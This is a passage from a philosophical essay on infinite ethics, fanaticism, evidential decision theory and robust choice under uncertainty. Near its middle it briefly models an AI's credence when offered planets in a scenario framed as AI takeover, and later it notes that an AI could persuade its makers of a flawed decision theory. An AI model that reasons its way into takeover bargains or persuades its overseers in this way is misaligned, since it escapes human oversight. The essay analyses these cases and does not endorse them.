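Finite losses now count, since harming the first generation lowers the total by exactly 1. Uncertain outcomes can also be compared. A 60% chance of the series of 2s and a 40% chance of nothing is worth 1.2ω, which is better than the ω from a guaranteed series of 1s. With ordinary infinity, both options have the same infinite value.

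The method can also distinguish between infinite futures that seem equally long. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation with finite energy could have infinitely many years of experience if it hibernated for ever longer periods between bursts of activity. Under Ord's method, such a future might be worth only about log ω, far less than a future of constant activity.

Some sums have no definite value. In the row of people at +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. Choosing between them requires an ultrafilter, a rule that sorts every set of positions in the row into large or small and uses the running totals at a large set of positions. Nobody can write out such a rule in full, so Ord leaves the value undetermined. But raising person 2 from −1 to +1 makes the running totals 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on. Each total from person 2 onwards is 2 higher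 than before, so the improvement is worth 2 under any ultrafilter.

Ord's method respects the Pareto principle, so it can't allow unlimited rearrangement. Adding an empty generation before the series 1, 2, 3, … turns it into 0, 1, 2, 3, … and lowers its value by ω, although every later generation is as well off as before. Counting across space also requires a starting point, and physics gives no reason to prefer one. Ord accepts that the method needs substantial further development before it works in a realistic universe.

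Unless one picks an arbitrary ultrafilter, Ord's method ranks series the same way as an older rule, under which one series is better than another if its running total eventually stays ahead. His method adds a measure of how much better one infinite future is than another, but it doesn't settle comparisons that the older rule left open.

### Worlds that cannot be ranked

Askell argues that no repair can rank everything, because four plausible principles together imply that many pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. The principles are:

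- the Pareto principle, applied to people
- transitivity, by which A is at least as good as C if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C
- the principle that a ranking can't depend on who the particular people are, so two pairs of worlds that differ only in this respect must have the same ranking
- the principle that for any pair of worlds, there is another possible pair just like it in which the same people have swapped roles

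The last two are weaker than the permutation principle because they allow people to change places only if they do so in both of the worlds being compared.

Her main example is a choice between two worlds that each have infinitely many islands and share no inhabitants. In Clement, three out of four people on every island are happy, and in Stormy only one out of four is. Clement seems obviously better. To test this, she divides Clement's people into infinite groups A, B and C, and Stormy's into D, E and F. She then imagines a copy of Clement with Stormy's people in it, and a copy of Stormy with Clement's people.

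| World | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clement | Happy | Sad | Sad | – | – | – |
| Stormy | – | – | – | Happy | Happy | Sad |
| Copy of Clement | – | – | – | Happy | Sad | Sad |
| Copy of Stormy | Happy | Happy | Sad | – | – | – |

Stormy is better than the copy of Clement, because group E is happier and nobody is sadder. Likewise, the copy of Stormy is better than Clement, because group B is happier and nobody is sadder. If Clement is at least as good as Stormy, then the copy of Clement must be at least as good as the copy of Stormy, because the two copies are related in exactly the same way as the originals. But then Clement would have to be better than itself, since it is at least as good as Stormy, which is better than the copy of Clement, which is at least as good as the copy of Stormy, which is better than Clement.

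A similar argument with different groups shows that Stormy isn't at least as good as Clement either. The result covers any two worlds with different inhabitants if they share the same lowest and highest levels of wellbeing and each has infinitely many people at both levels. A world where 99% of the people on every planet are happy would be incomparable with one where 1% are.

Askell keeps all four principles and accepts the incomparability. Carlsmith shows how this could be exploited. Someone starts with the world in which each person's wellbeing equals their number, and pays $1 to raise everyone by one unit. They then accept a swap for a world with different people and the same range of wellbeing, which is incomparable with both the original world and the improved one. Then they accept a swap back to the original world. They never traded for a worse world, but they have lost $1. An expansionist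 can avoid Askell's result by rejecting the Pareto principle for people, but must then care about how far apart people live.

### Acting on the part we can affect

Tarsney and Wilkinson think most decisions don't require a complete ranking. Nothing can travel faster than light, and life as we know it will end when the universe runs out of usable energy. The part of the universe we can affect is therefore probably finite, even if the whole is not. If two options differ only in that part, we can compare them by adding up the differences and ignoring everything else.

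Suppose the region within our reach could hold 10<sup>30</sup> good lives. An act that raises the chance of filling it by one percentage point is worth 10<sup>28</sup> lives, whether the rest of the universe is empty or contains infinitely many people.

Boltzmann brains are a possible exception, since they might keep forming by chance forever, even after the last stars have died. Small changes in gravity today could affect which ones form and what they experience. But nobody can predict how, so the probability we assign to each possible brain is the same whatever we do, and its value cancels out when we compare actions.

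The real exceptions require speculative physics. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or build computers that complete infinitely many operations in a finite time and use them to simulate infinitely many minds. Anything that makes humanity more likely to survive would then make an infinite population more likely to exist. The table shows the effect of an act that changes a probability by one percentage point.

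| Effect of the act | Expected difference for successive people | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An infinite population, all at +1, becomes more likely | +0.01, +0.01, +0.01, … | Better |
| An infinite population, alternating between +1 and −1, becomes more likely | +0.01, −0.01, +0.01, … | None |
| An infinite population is more likely to have levels of 2, 6, 2, 6, … than 3, 4, 3, 4, … | −0.01, +0.02, −0.01, … | None |

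If the differences in value between actions are clearly positive or negative, they strengthen the case for caring about the far future, although tiny probabilities of infinite payoffs would then outweigh every finite concern. If not, the actions may be incomparable.

Tarsney and Wilkinson admit that these difficulties may arise in the decisions that matter most to people who care about the far future. The success or failure of AI alignment has a predictable effect on whether humanity ever creates new universes, whereas what someone eats for breakfast probably does not. Reasoning as if only the finite part existed is therefore well supported for everyday choices, but for choices about human survival it also requires ignoring some very unlikely physics or finding a better rule for infinite cases.

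### If every history happens somewhere

Knutzen's *Every History* raises a different problem, which would remain even if one of the repairs worked. If space is infinite and filled with matter in varying arrangements, every finite history with a nonzero probability occurs somewhere. Eternal inflation and the many-worlds interpretation seem to have the same implication. In some regions, people exactly like us make the choices we didn't make. Gavrilo Princip shoots Archduke Franz Ferdinand in our history, but elsewhere his duplicate doesn't, and the First World War never starts.

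Knutzen adds that nothing we do affects which histories occur. Suppose you can easily help a woman called Ayumi, and that your duplicates help her duplicates in two thirds of cases. If you help, the Ayumi in front of you is better off. But the laws of physics set that proportion, and your choice doesn't change it. By helping, you learn that you are in one of the histories where Ayumi gets help, and those histories would have existed anyway.

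The same goes for extinction. In some histories humanity lasts for billions of years, and in others it died out in the last ice age. Knutzen asks why someone who takes "the point of view of the universe", with no special concern for any place, should care which kind of history we are in. Tarsney and Wilkinson's method can rank survival above extinction, but Knutzen thinks it doesn't explain why the difference here should matter from that standpoint.

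Knutzen doesn't conclude that nothing matters. In his view, a father who hears his daughter crying has the same reason to comfort her however many other fathers there are, and slavery is wrong whatever happens in distant galaxies. He thinks that a duty to promote value must mean promoting it around here, and that consequentialists can adapt their theories accordingly. He calls the challenge strong but not necessarily decisive.

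Knutzen's argument is weaker than it looks, because it rests on the assumption that the value of the universe depends only on which kinds of history occur and in what proportions. In the endless row of people at +1 and −1, helping person 2 doesn't change the proportion of happy people either, yet person 2 is better off and nobody is worse off. Anyone who accepts the Pareto principle can say that the whole universe is better because one person was helped. Knutzen's conclusion follows only if the overall pattern is all that matters, a view close to the permutation principle, which most of the field has given up.

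Every History poses a bigger problem for the quantum coin, because if every possible history occurs, humanity survives somewhere even if no one uses the coin. The coin then appeals only to someone who cares about the share of our own branches in which humanity survives.

### Infinitely many copies

The advice to consider only the finite part we can affect assumes causal decision theory. For an evidential decision theorist, a choice is also evidence about the choices of similar people elsewhere. An infinite universe contains infinitely many such people, even without speculative physics, so a harm as small as a papercut becomes an infinite amount of pain. Carlsmith imagines someone choosing between spending $5,000 on a family holiday and donating it to save a life. Her donating would be strong evidence that infinitely many people like her do the same, in which case infinitely many lives are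 saved and infinitely many families lose their holidays.

The donor's decision should still be easy, because each life saved is worth more than the holiday given up for it. But only some of the repairs let her conclude that donating is better. If a life is worth 100 units and a holiday 1, the differences are +100, −1, +100, −1 and so on. Their sum depends on the order in which they are added, since one could list 200 lost holidays for every life saved. Summing over expanding regions favors donating if the donors and the people they save are spread evenly through space, because any large region then contains about as many donors as people saved. An evidential decision theorist in an infinite universe therefore needs a rule that accounts for where people are.

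The calculations behind evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) need the same kind of rule. In Treutlein's model, the value of a policy grows with the number of other players, so with infinitely many players every worthwhile policy has infinite value. The average value per player can still rank the policies, but a single player's own contribution to it disappears, and it depends on what share of the players hold each set of values. With infinitely many players of each type, that share is undefined until someone specifies how to count the players.

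### Counting observers

Bostrom's simulation argument also depends on the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated. If infinitely many such people are simulated and infinitely many are not, the fraction is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

Suppose every real planet like ours has 99 simulated copies. If one lists each real planet followed by its copies, 99% of the list is simulated. But one can also list 99 real planets, then one simulated planet, and keep repeating that pattern. This list still includes every planet exactly once, but only 1% of it is simulated.

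Ord's numbers can measure such proportions once the order is fixed. Half of the whole numbers are even, and the square numbers are an infinitely small but nonzero share, even though they can be paired one to one with the whole numbers. The obvious order for planets is by distance. If the simulations run close to the planets they copy, 99% of the observers in any large region of space are simulated, which matches the intuitive answer.

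Eternal inflation makes the choice harder because new regions keep forming faster than old ones develop. Suppose that each region has one real history and 99 simulations of it, which start three periods later, and that ten times as many regions form in each period as in the one before. If we count region by region, 99% of histories are simulated. If we count everything that has happened anywhere up to a given moment, only about 9% are simulated, because there are a thousand regions for every one old enough to contain simulations. Physicists call the choice between such counting rules the measure problem, and they haven't agreed on a solution.

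The rules for self-locating belief don't provide a way to compare these actions. The self-indication assumption implies that, before anyone makes an astronomical observation, we should be certain of any theory with infinitely many observers in our position over any theory with finitely many. It doesn't determine which of two infinite theories is more likely.

An AI that receives Matolcsi's offer would face the same uncertainty. If it were offered ten planets for giving up one, it would accept if its credence that it is in a suitable simulation exceeded 1 in 11, or 9.1%. If the histories in the inflation example were AI takeovers, an AI that counted region by region would arrive at a credence of 99% and accept, while one that counted up to a given moment would arrive at 9.0% and narrowly refuse.

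## Small probabilities of very large stakes

The simplest way to deal with uncertain physics is to multiply the probability of each assumption by what is at stake if it is true, and add up the results. With this method, an assumption that is probably false can determine which strategy to choose if the stakes are large enough.

Suppose an evidential decision theorist can give up 10 units of value to help distant agents who have other goals. She has a 99% credence that there are no such agents, in which case the sacrifice gains nothing. She has a 1% credence in a large world with a million agents who will choose as she does, each producing 1 unit by her standards if they help. The expected value of helping is 0.99 × −10 = −9.9 from the likely case plus 0.01 × (1,000,000 − 10) = 9,999.9 from the unlikely one, or 9,990 units in total. She should therefore help, as she should at any credence in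 the large world above 1 in 100,000. Even if her choice makes each distant agent only one percentage point more likely to help, her expected gain is 90 units.

A causal decision theorist would leave the distant agents out of the sum, because she can't affect them. Someone unsure which decision theory is right therefore has a second uncertainty, about whether to count those agents.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

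*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, argues that altruists should usually follow evidential decision theory even if they think causal decision theory is much more likely to be right. Its main example is Newcomb's problem with medicine instead of money. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected you to take only box B, and is empty otherwise.

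Under causal decision theory, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only box B. Under evidential decision theory, taking only box B saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Someone with a 1% credence in evidential decision theory and 99% in causal decision theory can weight each difference by her credence in that theory. This gives 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives in favour of taking only box B and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 in favour of taking both, so she takes both.

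If other agents face similar choices and her choice is evidence about theirs, the stakes rise under evidential decision theory, but the causal stakes remain one life. She should take one box once the evidential stakes are more than 11.25 times as high as before. If her taking one box is evidence that raises the probability of each other agent doing the same by one percentage point, about 1,025 other agents are enough.

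She may also doubt that the world is large. Suppose she has a 1% credence in a million such agents and otherwise expects none. The evidential stakes are then 8.8 × (1 + 0.01 × 10,000), or about 889 lives. Weighted by her 1% credence in evidential decision theory, they count as 8.9, still nine times the weight on the causal side. Her decision depends on a 1-in-10,000 chance that the world is large and evidential decision theory is also right.

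The agents could be future people on Earth rather than beings in other galaxies. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate by Bostrom that Earth could support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, and only about one in ten trillion of those people would have to face a similar choice for the Wager to work. The Wager therefore depends less on cosmology than most of the other proposals, although it requires humanity to last.

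It has four premises:

1. You have some credence in evidential decision theory.
2. Your choices are correlated with those of many other agents, and you care about the results of their choices.
3. You can measure what is at stake under each decision theory on the same scale.
4. If you are unsure which theory is right, you should hedge, which means giving extra weight to the theory with more at stake.

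### Hedging and comparing stakes

The case for hedging starts with intuitions about extreme examples. Suppose the closed box contains a million doses if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and the open box contains a stick of gum. Taking the gum as well seems foolish, even to someone who favours causal decision theory. If the open box also contains a million doses and the predictor adds the gum to the closed box, taking both boxes seems right. MacAskill and colleagues report a survey in which people were more likely to take only the closed box when more was at stake under evidential decision theory.

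They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct and costs $5 to read. Refusing to pay seems reckless when lives are at stake. But if people should do what the correct theory recommends, whatever they believe, the book is a waste of money, since they could take the right number of boxes without it.

One difficulty with hedging between decision theories is an infinite regress. Someone who does this should presumably also hedge between rules for hedging, and then between rules for choosing those rules. For example, nobody can be certain that it is wrong to follow whichever theory you find most probable instead of hedging. MacAskill and colleagues have no solution, so they defend only the claim that if you should hedge, you should generally follow evidential decision theory.

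Causal and evidential decision theorists can agree completely about how good each outcome is. They multiply the same values by different probabilities, so a life saved counts the same under both theories. Stakes are often harder to compare between ethical theories. A utilitarian and a believer in absolute duties, for example, have no common unit for how wrong it is to push one man off a bridge to save five.

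A critic might say that this scale is biased towards evidential decision theory, just as a similar scale would be biased towards total utilitarianism over average utilitarianism. Suppose both kinds of utilitarian place the same value on an extra unit of wellbeing in a world with one person. In a world of 8 billion, giving everyone an extra unit matters 8 billion times as much to the total utilitarian as to the average utilitarian, so the total view always wins. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale sometimes favours causal decision theory. In their example, box A holds $10,000 for charity and box B may hold $20,000. Your evil twin faces the same problem with half the money, always chooses as you do, and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes your charity's work. Taking both boxes gains $10,000 on the causal view, while taking only box B gains $4,800 on the evidential view. The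 common scale is therefore the Wager's most secure premise, and the obligation to hedge is much easier to doubt.

### Agents who do the opposite

Some agents may tend to take both boxes when you take one. If they were as common as agents who choose as you do, the evidence your choice gives about the two groups would cancel out. MacAskill and colleagues think this would be a striking coincidence. They expect agents who choose as you do to be more common, unless you have some reason to think you are unusual. If agents who choose the opposite were more common, even someone certain of evidential decision theory should take both boxes.

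The expected effect is also zero if you are completely ignorant about whether matching or opposing agents are more numerous. But a slight lean is enough to restore it. If you have a 51% credence that matching agents outnumber opposing ones by a million, and a 49% credence in the reverse, the expected surplus is 20,000 matching agents, about 20 times what the Wager requires at a correlation of one percentage point.

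DiGiovanni doubts evidential cooperation on the grounds that agents are probably much more correlated with those who share their values. This doesn't weaken the medical example, where you want agents who share your values to save more lives. But it does limit what follows from the Wager. A person could accept the Wager, adopt evidential decision theory, and still conclude that helping agents with other values isn't worthwhile.

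In an infinite world, the totals are equal whatever you choose, so MacAskill and colleagues compare expected value over expanding regions instead. The evidential stakes grow without limit as the region expands, while the causal stakes stay the same. Given any nonzero credence in evidential decision theory, its recommendation therefore eventually prevails, regardless of exactly how one converts stakes between the theories. As with other methods based on regions, the result depends on where people are located. If the people saved by opposing agents lived closer to you than those saved by matching agents, the recommendation could flip.

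The infinite version of the argument also differs in kind from the finite one. Hedging against a 1% chance of being wrong is ordinary prudence, but the infinite version would support hedging just as strongly at a credence of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

### The case for fanaticism

Fanaticism means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any sure, modest good. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* illustrates it with a choice between two charities. Donating $2,000 to one will certainly save a life by preventing malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter Wilkinson expects to be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, this research might allow infinitely many happy lives. Maximising expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

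*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to avoid such conclusions. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with 99.9% probability. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and barely changes the risk. After 693 trades, the ticket has about a 50% chance of working. After 50,000, it offers 10<sup>50,000</sup> years with a probability below 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>, and the person dies that night.

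There are three ways to respond:

- Be reckless and accept the final ticket.
- Be timid and refuse a trade somewhere along the way, however large the extra payoff.
- Deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas give an example that makes timidity less attractive. A machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 people. Someone upgrades it so that, once switched on, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. This is surely an improvement. Each further upgrade multiplies the number saved when the machine works by ten and lowers the number saved when it fails by one. After 1,000 upgrades, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> people and saves nobody if it fails. Anyone who thinks the original machine was at least as good as this one must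 reject at least one of the upgrades.

Wilkinson's main argument concerns parts of the universe that we can't affect. He relies on a weak principle called stochastic dominance. Under this principle, one option is at least as good as another if, for every level of total value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level. It is better if the chance is also higher for some level.

Suppose someone would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives. She is also unsure how much value there was in ancient Egypt. If her uncertainty is spread widely enough and the long shot has a large enough payoff, the long shot gives a better chance of reaching any given total value. A Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very long tails, is wide enough if its middle half spans 2 billion lives' worth of value. Stochastic dominance then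 requires her to take the long shot, even though her choice has no effect on Egypt.

The problem becomes stranger if she can research the past. She knows beforehand that if she learned exactly how much value it contained, she would go back to preferring the sure life, whatever the amount. Yet she must choose the long shot until she has done the research.

Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes stochastic dominance as an alternative to ranking options by expected value. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that our actual uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has the wide spread required in the Egypt example. Stochastic dominance would then require us to accept many long shots with probabilities down to one in a billion, and probably lower. Uncertainty about the size of the world would therefore be a reason to take long shots, but only for people who judge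 an act by the total value of the universe rather than only by the difference they make.

### What fanaticism costs

Wilkinson concludes that accepting fanaticism is better than the alternatives, but fanaticism has troubling results of its own. The St Petersburg gamble gives a ½ chance of 2 units of value, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The gamble therefore seems better than every result it can produce. Someone who had played it would want to swap her winnings for a new gamble, however much she had won. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any reckless view leads to a similar puzzle, provided it respects a few basic principles.

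Reckless people also become obsessed with infinity, since they prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build a utopia, but they would spend almost everything on looking for a way around the laws of physics, and would never stop unless they became completely certain. Ord's infinite numbers do not prevent this obsession. If heaven is worth kω, a probability p of reaching it is worth pkω. A higher probability is worth more, but any probability above zero is worth more than any finite good.

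Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. These findings show that people neglect small risks they should take seriously, but not that a tiny risk should ever outweigh everything else.

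The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value does well over many repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to repeat such long shots enough times. Wilkinson answers that many agents make decisions that affect the world, so some of their long shots will succeed. His answer holds for independent gambles but not for bets on physics, because if the universe has the wrong structure for positronium computers, everyone who bets on them loses.

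### Three ways to resist

An agent can have a **bounded utility** function, which limits how good any outcome can be. Suppose the utility of n good lives is n / (n + 1,000,000), which never reaches 1. A one-in-a-billion chance of any number of lives is then worth less than 10<sup>−9</sup>, while one sure life is worth about 10<sup>−6</sup> if there are few others.

The drawback, which Ord also points out, is that an additional happy life no longer always adds the same value. Its value now depends on how many good lives there are elsewhere. If distant galaxies contain a billion good lives, one more is worth only about 10<sup>−12</sup>.

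A ceiling can also lead the agent to take a different kind of long shot, betting that the world is small. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that distant galaxies contain a billion good lives and a 0.1% chance that they are empty. (This ignores everyone already on Earth.) One project creates 1,000 good lives if the galaxies are inhabited, and another creates ten if they are empty. With this utility function, the project that creates ten lives has about ten times the expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas give a similar example, in which citizens of a utopia help a few people only in the unlikely case that their happy history is a hoax.

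An agent could treat any probability below a threshold as zero. But the result depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. A 1% credence in a large world might be split evenly among 200 cosmological models, at 0.005% each. With a threshold of 0.01%, she would ignore every one of them.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ignores the best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes except to break ties. Dividing the possibilities more finely then makes no difference. But 10<sup>80</sup> good lives with a probability just below the threshold are still no better than a single life with a probability just above it. And with a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the agent would give up any sure good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough one, which is hardly less fanatical.

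**Risk aversion.** In expected utility theory, a risk-averse agent has a concave utility function. Concavity avoids fanaticism only if it puts a ceiling on utility, which brings back the problems above. Another approach gives less weight to unlikely good outcomes. If the agent squares each probability, a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion. The payoff then has to be a trillion times as good as the guaranteed alternative instead of a million times, but the agent still takes the gamble if the payoff is large enough.

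Someone who settles on a bounded theory may still be reckless, because she probably has some credence in an unbounded one, such as total utilitarianism. If she maximises expected utility across ethical theories and gives each theory some positive weight, her overall utility is a weighted sum of theirs. One unbounded term makes the whole sum unbounded, so she ends up reckless.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) compares rules for preventing an unlikely theory with very large stakes from determining the choice. In its example, a theory with 1% credence gives two acts scores of −10,000 and −1,000. After weighting by credence, the 9,000-point difference still counts for 90 points, which can outweigh all the other theories. Choosing the act with the highest median score avoids the problem completely, and averaging after removing the extreme scores partly avoids it.

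A median rule would also block the Evidentialist's Wager, but it has a serious drawback, because someone with a 51% credence in causal decision theory would follow that theory whatever was at stake. In the gum example, she would take both boxes, despite a 49% credence that this is a terrible choice.

### Wagers that conflict

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can also support opposite actions. In Tomasik's argument about simulations, an altruist might act as if she were in base reality even if she probably isn't, because people there may be able to influence a vast future. But simulators might have far more to give than anyone in our universe could produce, which seems like a reason to act as if we are simulated. The table gives invented numbers for someone choosing between helping people now and working on the far future.

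| Possibility | Probability | Act it favours | Lives gained if true | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping now works in any world | 1 | Helping now | 100 | 100 |
| We are in base reality | 10<sup>−6</sup> | Far-future work | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Simulators reward helping now | 10<sup>−20</sup> | Helping now | 10<sup>40</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Simulators reward far-future work | 0.9 × 10<sup>−20</sup> | Far-future work | 10<sup>40</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

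Far-future work is 10 million times as valuable as helping now if the simulators' rewards are left out, but including them puts helping now ahead by about 10<sup>19</sup> lives. If the probabilities in the last two rows were swapped, far-future work would be ahead by the same margin. The decision therefore depends on which of two unlikely stories about simulators is slightly more likely, and nobody has any evidence about that.

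One response to small probabilities of very large stakes is that they cancel out. In the puzzle called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. Hiller and Hasan (2023) propose a "many muggers" answer in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. For every mugger who might reward you for paying, there could be others who would reward you for refusing. But Barrett thinks it would be "suspiciously convenient" if the probabilities of infinite value always balanced exactly (*In Defence of Moderation*).

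Barrett's point also applies to finite stakes if they are large enough. In the table, the case for far-future work could decide the matter only if the two stories about simulators were equally probable to within about one part in 100 billion. Nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely. Treating the stories as equally likely is a reasonable choice about what to ignore, but the calculation doesn't justify it.

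Ignoring small probabilities changes the answer again, and the result depends on the threshold. If the altruist ignores probabilities below one in a billion, she disregards both stories about simulators and chooses far-future work. If she ignores those below one in 100,000, she also disregards the base-reality scenario and helps people now.

The conflict is much less serious in the case of the million distant agents. A 1% credence in a large world rests partly on measurements and physical theory, and an agent's own reasoning gives her some reason to expect others to choose as she does rather than the opposite. To reverse the result, a rival hypothesis would need comparable stakes and a comparable probability. Large stakes are easy to invent, so a wager needs evidence that it is more probable than its opposite.

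## Choosing actions that hold up whichever assumptions are true

When people can't say how likely each assumption is, they often look for robust actions, meaning ones that hold up whichever assumptions are true. "Holding up" can mean at least four things, and the best action can depend on which meaning is used. In the invented example below, a funder has four plans whose value depends on whether distant civilisations respond to our choices. A plan's regret is how much less value it has than the best plan for the same situation.

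| Plan | Value if they respond | Value if they don't | Largest regret | Average at 10% credence | Average at 30% credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a response | 20 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Ignore the possibility | 2 | 10 | 18 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Half of each | 11 | 5 | 9 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Play safe | 6 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 6 |

- No plan is best under every assumption. If one were, credences wouldn't matter.
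- Playing safe is the only plan that is acceptable under every assumption, if "acceptable" means a value of at least 6.
- Doing half of each has the smallest worst-case regret.
- Ignoring the possibility is best on average over a range of credences, from 10% to 30%.

Whether a plan is acceptable depends on where the funder sets the minimum. Minimising the largest regret ignores probability, and the funder's choice can change when a plan she would reject is added. Suppose she discovers a fifth plan, worth −5 if the civilisations respond and 22 if they don't. Its largest regret is 25, so she won't choose it. But adding it raises the largest regret to 17 for doing half of each and to only 16 for playing safe, so she switches to playing safe.

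Averaging over a range of credences gives no single answer if the best plan changes within the range. At a credence of 40%, betting on a response is worth 8 and ignoring the possibility is worth 6.8. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) describes a weaker rule called maximality, which rejects a plan only if some other plan is better at every credence in the range. For credences from 10% to 40%, maximality rules out playing safe and allows the other three plans.

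### Dividing effort by credence

A funder who thinks there is a 30% chance the civilisations will respond could put 30% of her budget into the bet and 70% into the plan that ignores the possibility. She then gets 7.4 units if they respond and 7 if they don't. The average is 7.1, slightly below the 7.6 she would average by putting everything into that plan, but she no longer risks getting only 2.

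This division is exactly right in one special case. Two assumptions are equally important, effort spent on the wrong one achieves nothing, and the value of effort is the logarithm of the amount spent. If x is the share of the budget for an assumption with credence p, the expected value is

p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x)

which is highest when x = p. If value is the square root of the amount spent, an assumption with a 30% credence should get only about 16% of the budget. If value is linear, it should get nothing.

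Dividing effort by credence also ignores stakes. An assumption with a 1% credence gets 1% of the effort whether ten lives or ten billion depend on it. This prevents fanaticism, but the stakes should have some influence. Some choices also can't be divided. For example, an AI can't split a single decision 60/40 between causal and evidential decision theory when the two recommend different actions.

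### A parliament of views

Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested another procedure for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to their credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result. The procedure can also be used for uncertainty about physics or decision theory.

Suppose 60 delegates accept only causal reasoning and 40 accept evidential cooperation. Control of the research budget is worth 10 units to the causal side and 3 to the evidential side. Control of how an AI handles compromise is worth 1 unit to the causal side and 20 to the evidential side. Under ordinary majority voting, the causal side wins both votes and has no reason to bargain. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that each side's chance of winning a vote equals its share of the votes. Without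 a deal, the causal side then expects 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 units and the evidential side expects 0.4 × 23 = 9.2. If they agree that each side controls the issue it values most, the causal side gets 10 and the evidential side gets 20. The option with the most votes still wins, so no lottery is actually held.

The parliament can find compromises that a fixed division of the budget would miss. But whoever uses it has to guess what imaginary delegates would agree to, and that depends on the bargaining rules and on what happens if they reach no agreement.

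### Keeping options open

If the funder with a 30% credence could learn the truth before acting, she would expect 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13 units instead of 7.6. Waiting is therefore worth up to 5.4 units to her. But if there is a 10% chance the answer arrives in time, waiting is worth only about half a unit.

Waiting therefore makes the most sense for questions that research can answer, such as whether dark energy has weakened. A plan put on hold until physicists settle the size of the universe or the interpretation of quantum mechanics may never be carried out.

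Learning more can also close off options. Finnveden warned that an AI could lose the benefits of evidential cooperation by learning too much about other civilisations. Matolcsi's offer likewise requires an AI to commit before it investigates whether its world is real.

### Leaving the question to wiser successors

Future people or AIs may understand these questions better than we do. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubts that human research will settle decision theory firmly enough to build the answer into an AI. Any theory we choose might have a flaw that other agents could exploit. He thinks it matters more that an advanced AI can find and correct flaws in its own decision theory.

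This changes the task but doesn't make it easy. Programmers can test whether an AI's code works, but there is no agreed answer to Newcomb's problem to check its reasoning against. An AI that is much better at persuasion than at philosophy could convince its makers of a bad theory.

Leaving a decision to successors also works only if they exist, are wise enough and still want to do what we hoped. If those conditions have probabilities of 80%, 70% and 90%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, all three hold about half of the time. In the funder's case, suppose successors who know the truth would achieve 13 units if all three conditions hold and nothing otherwise. Leaving the decision to them then achieves about 6.6 units on average, less than the 7.6 she can get by acting now. Waiting is better only if the combined probability is above about 58%.

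### When we can't list the possibilities

All of these procedures need a list of possibilities and some idea of how likely each one is. Some philosophers think a credence needn't be a single number. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014), which applies this idea to cosmology, quotes James Joyce's view that beliefs shouldn't be "more definitive or unambiguous than the evidence we have for them". Joyce represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, and requires a preference for one act over another only when the first has higher expected utility on every function in the set.

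*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates why a single probability may not be enough to represent uncertainty. Half the balls in one urn are red and half are black, while another urn contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People who prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins, can't be following a single probability, because ignorance about the second urn seems to make red and black equally likely there too. But suppose their probability of drawing red from the second urn ranges from 30% to 70%, and they judge each bet by its worst case. A bet that pays $100 if it wins is then worth $50 on the first urn and only $30 on the second, for either colour.

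DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that our credences about the whole future are far too imprecise to guide action. His argument concerns impartial altruists, who count all consequences equally wherever they occur. It has three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on these grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
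2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect this of either act, or to expect a tie.
3. Our understanding is that coarse for every pair of acts.

It follows that no act is preferable to any other because of its total consequences.

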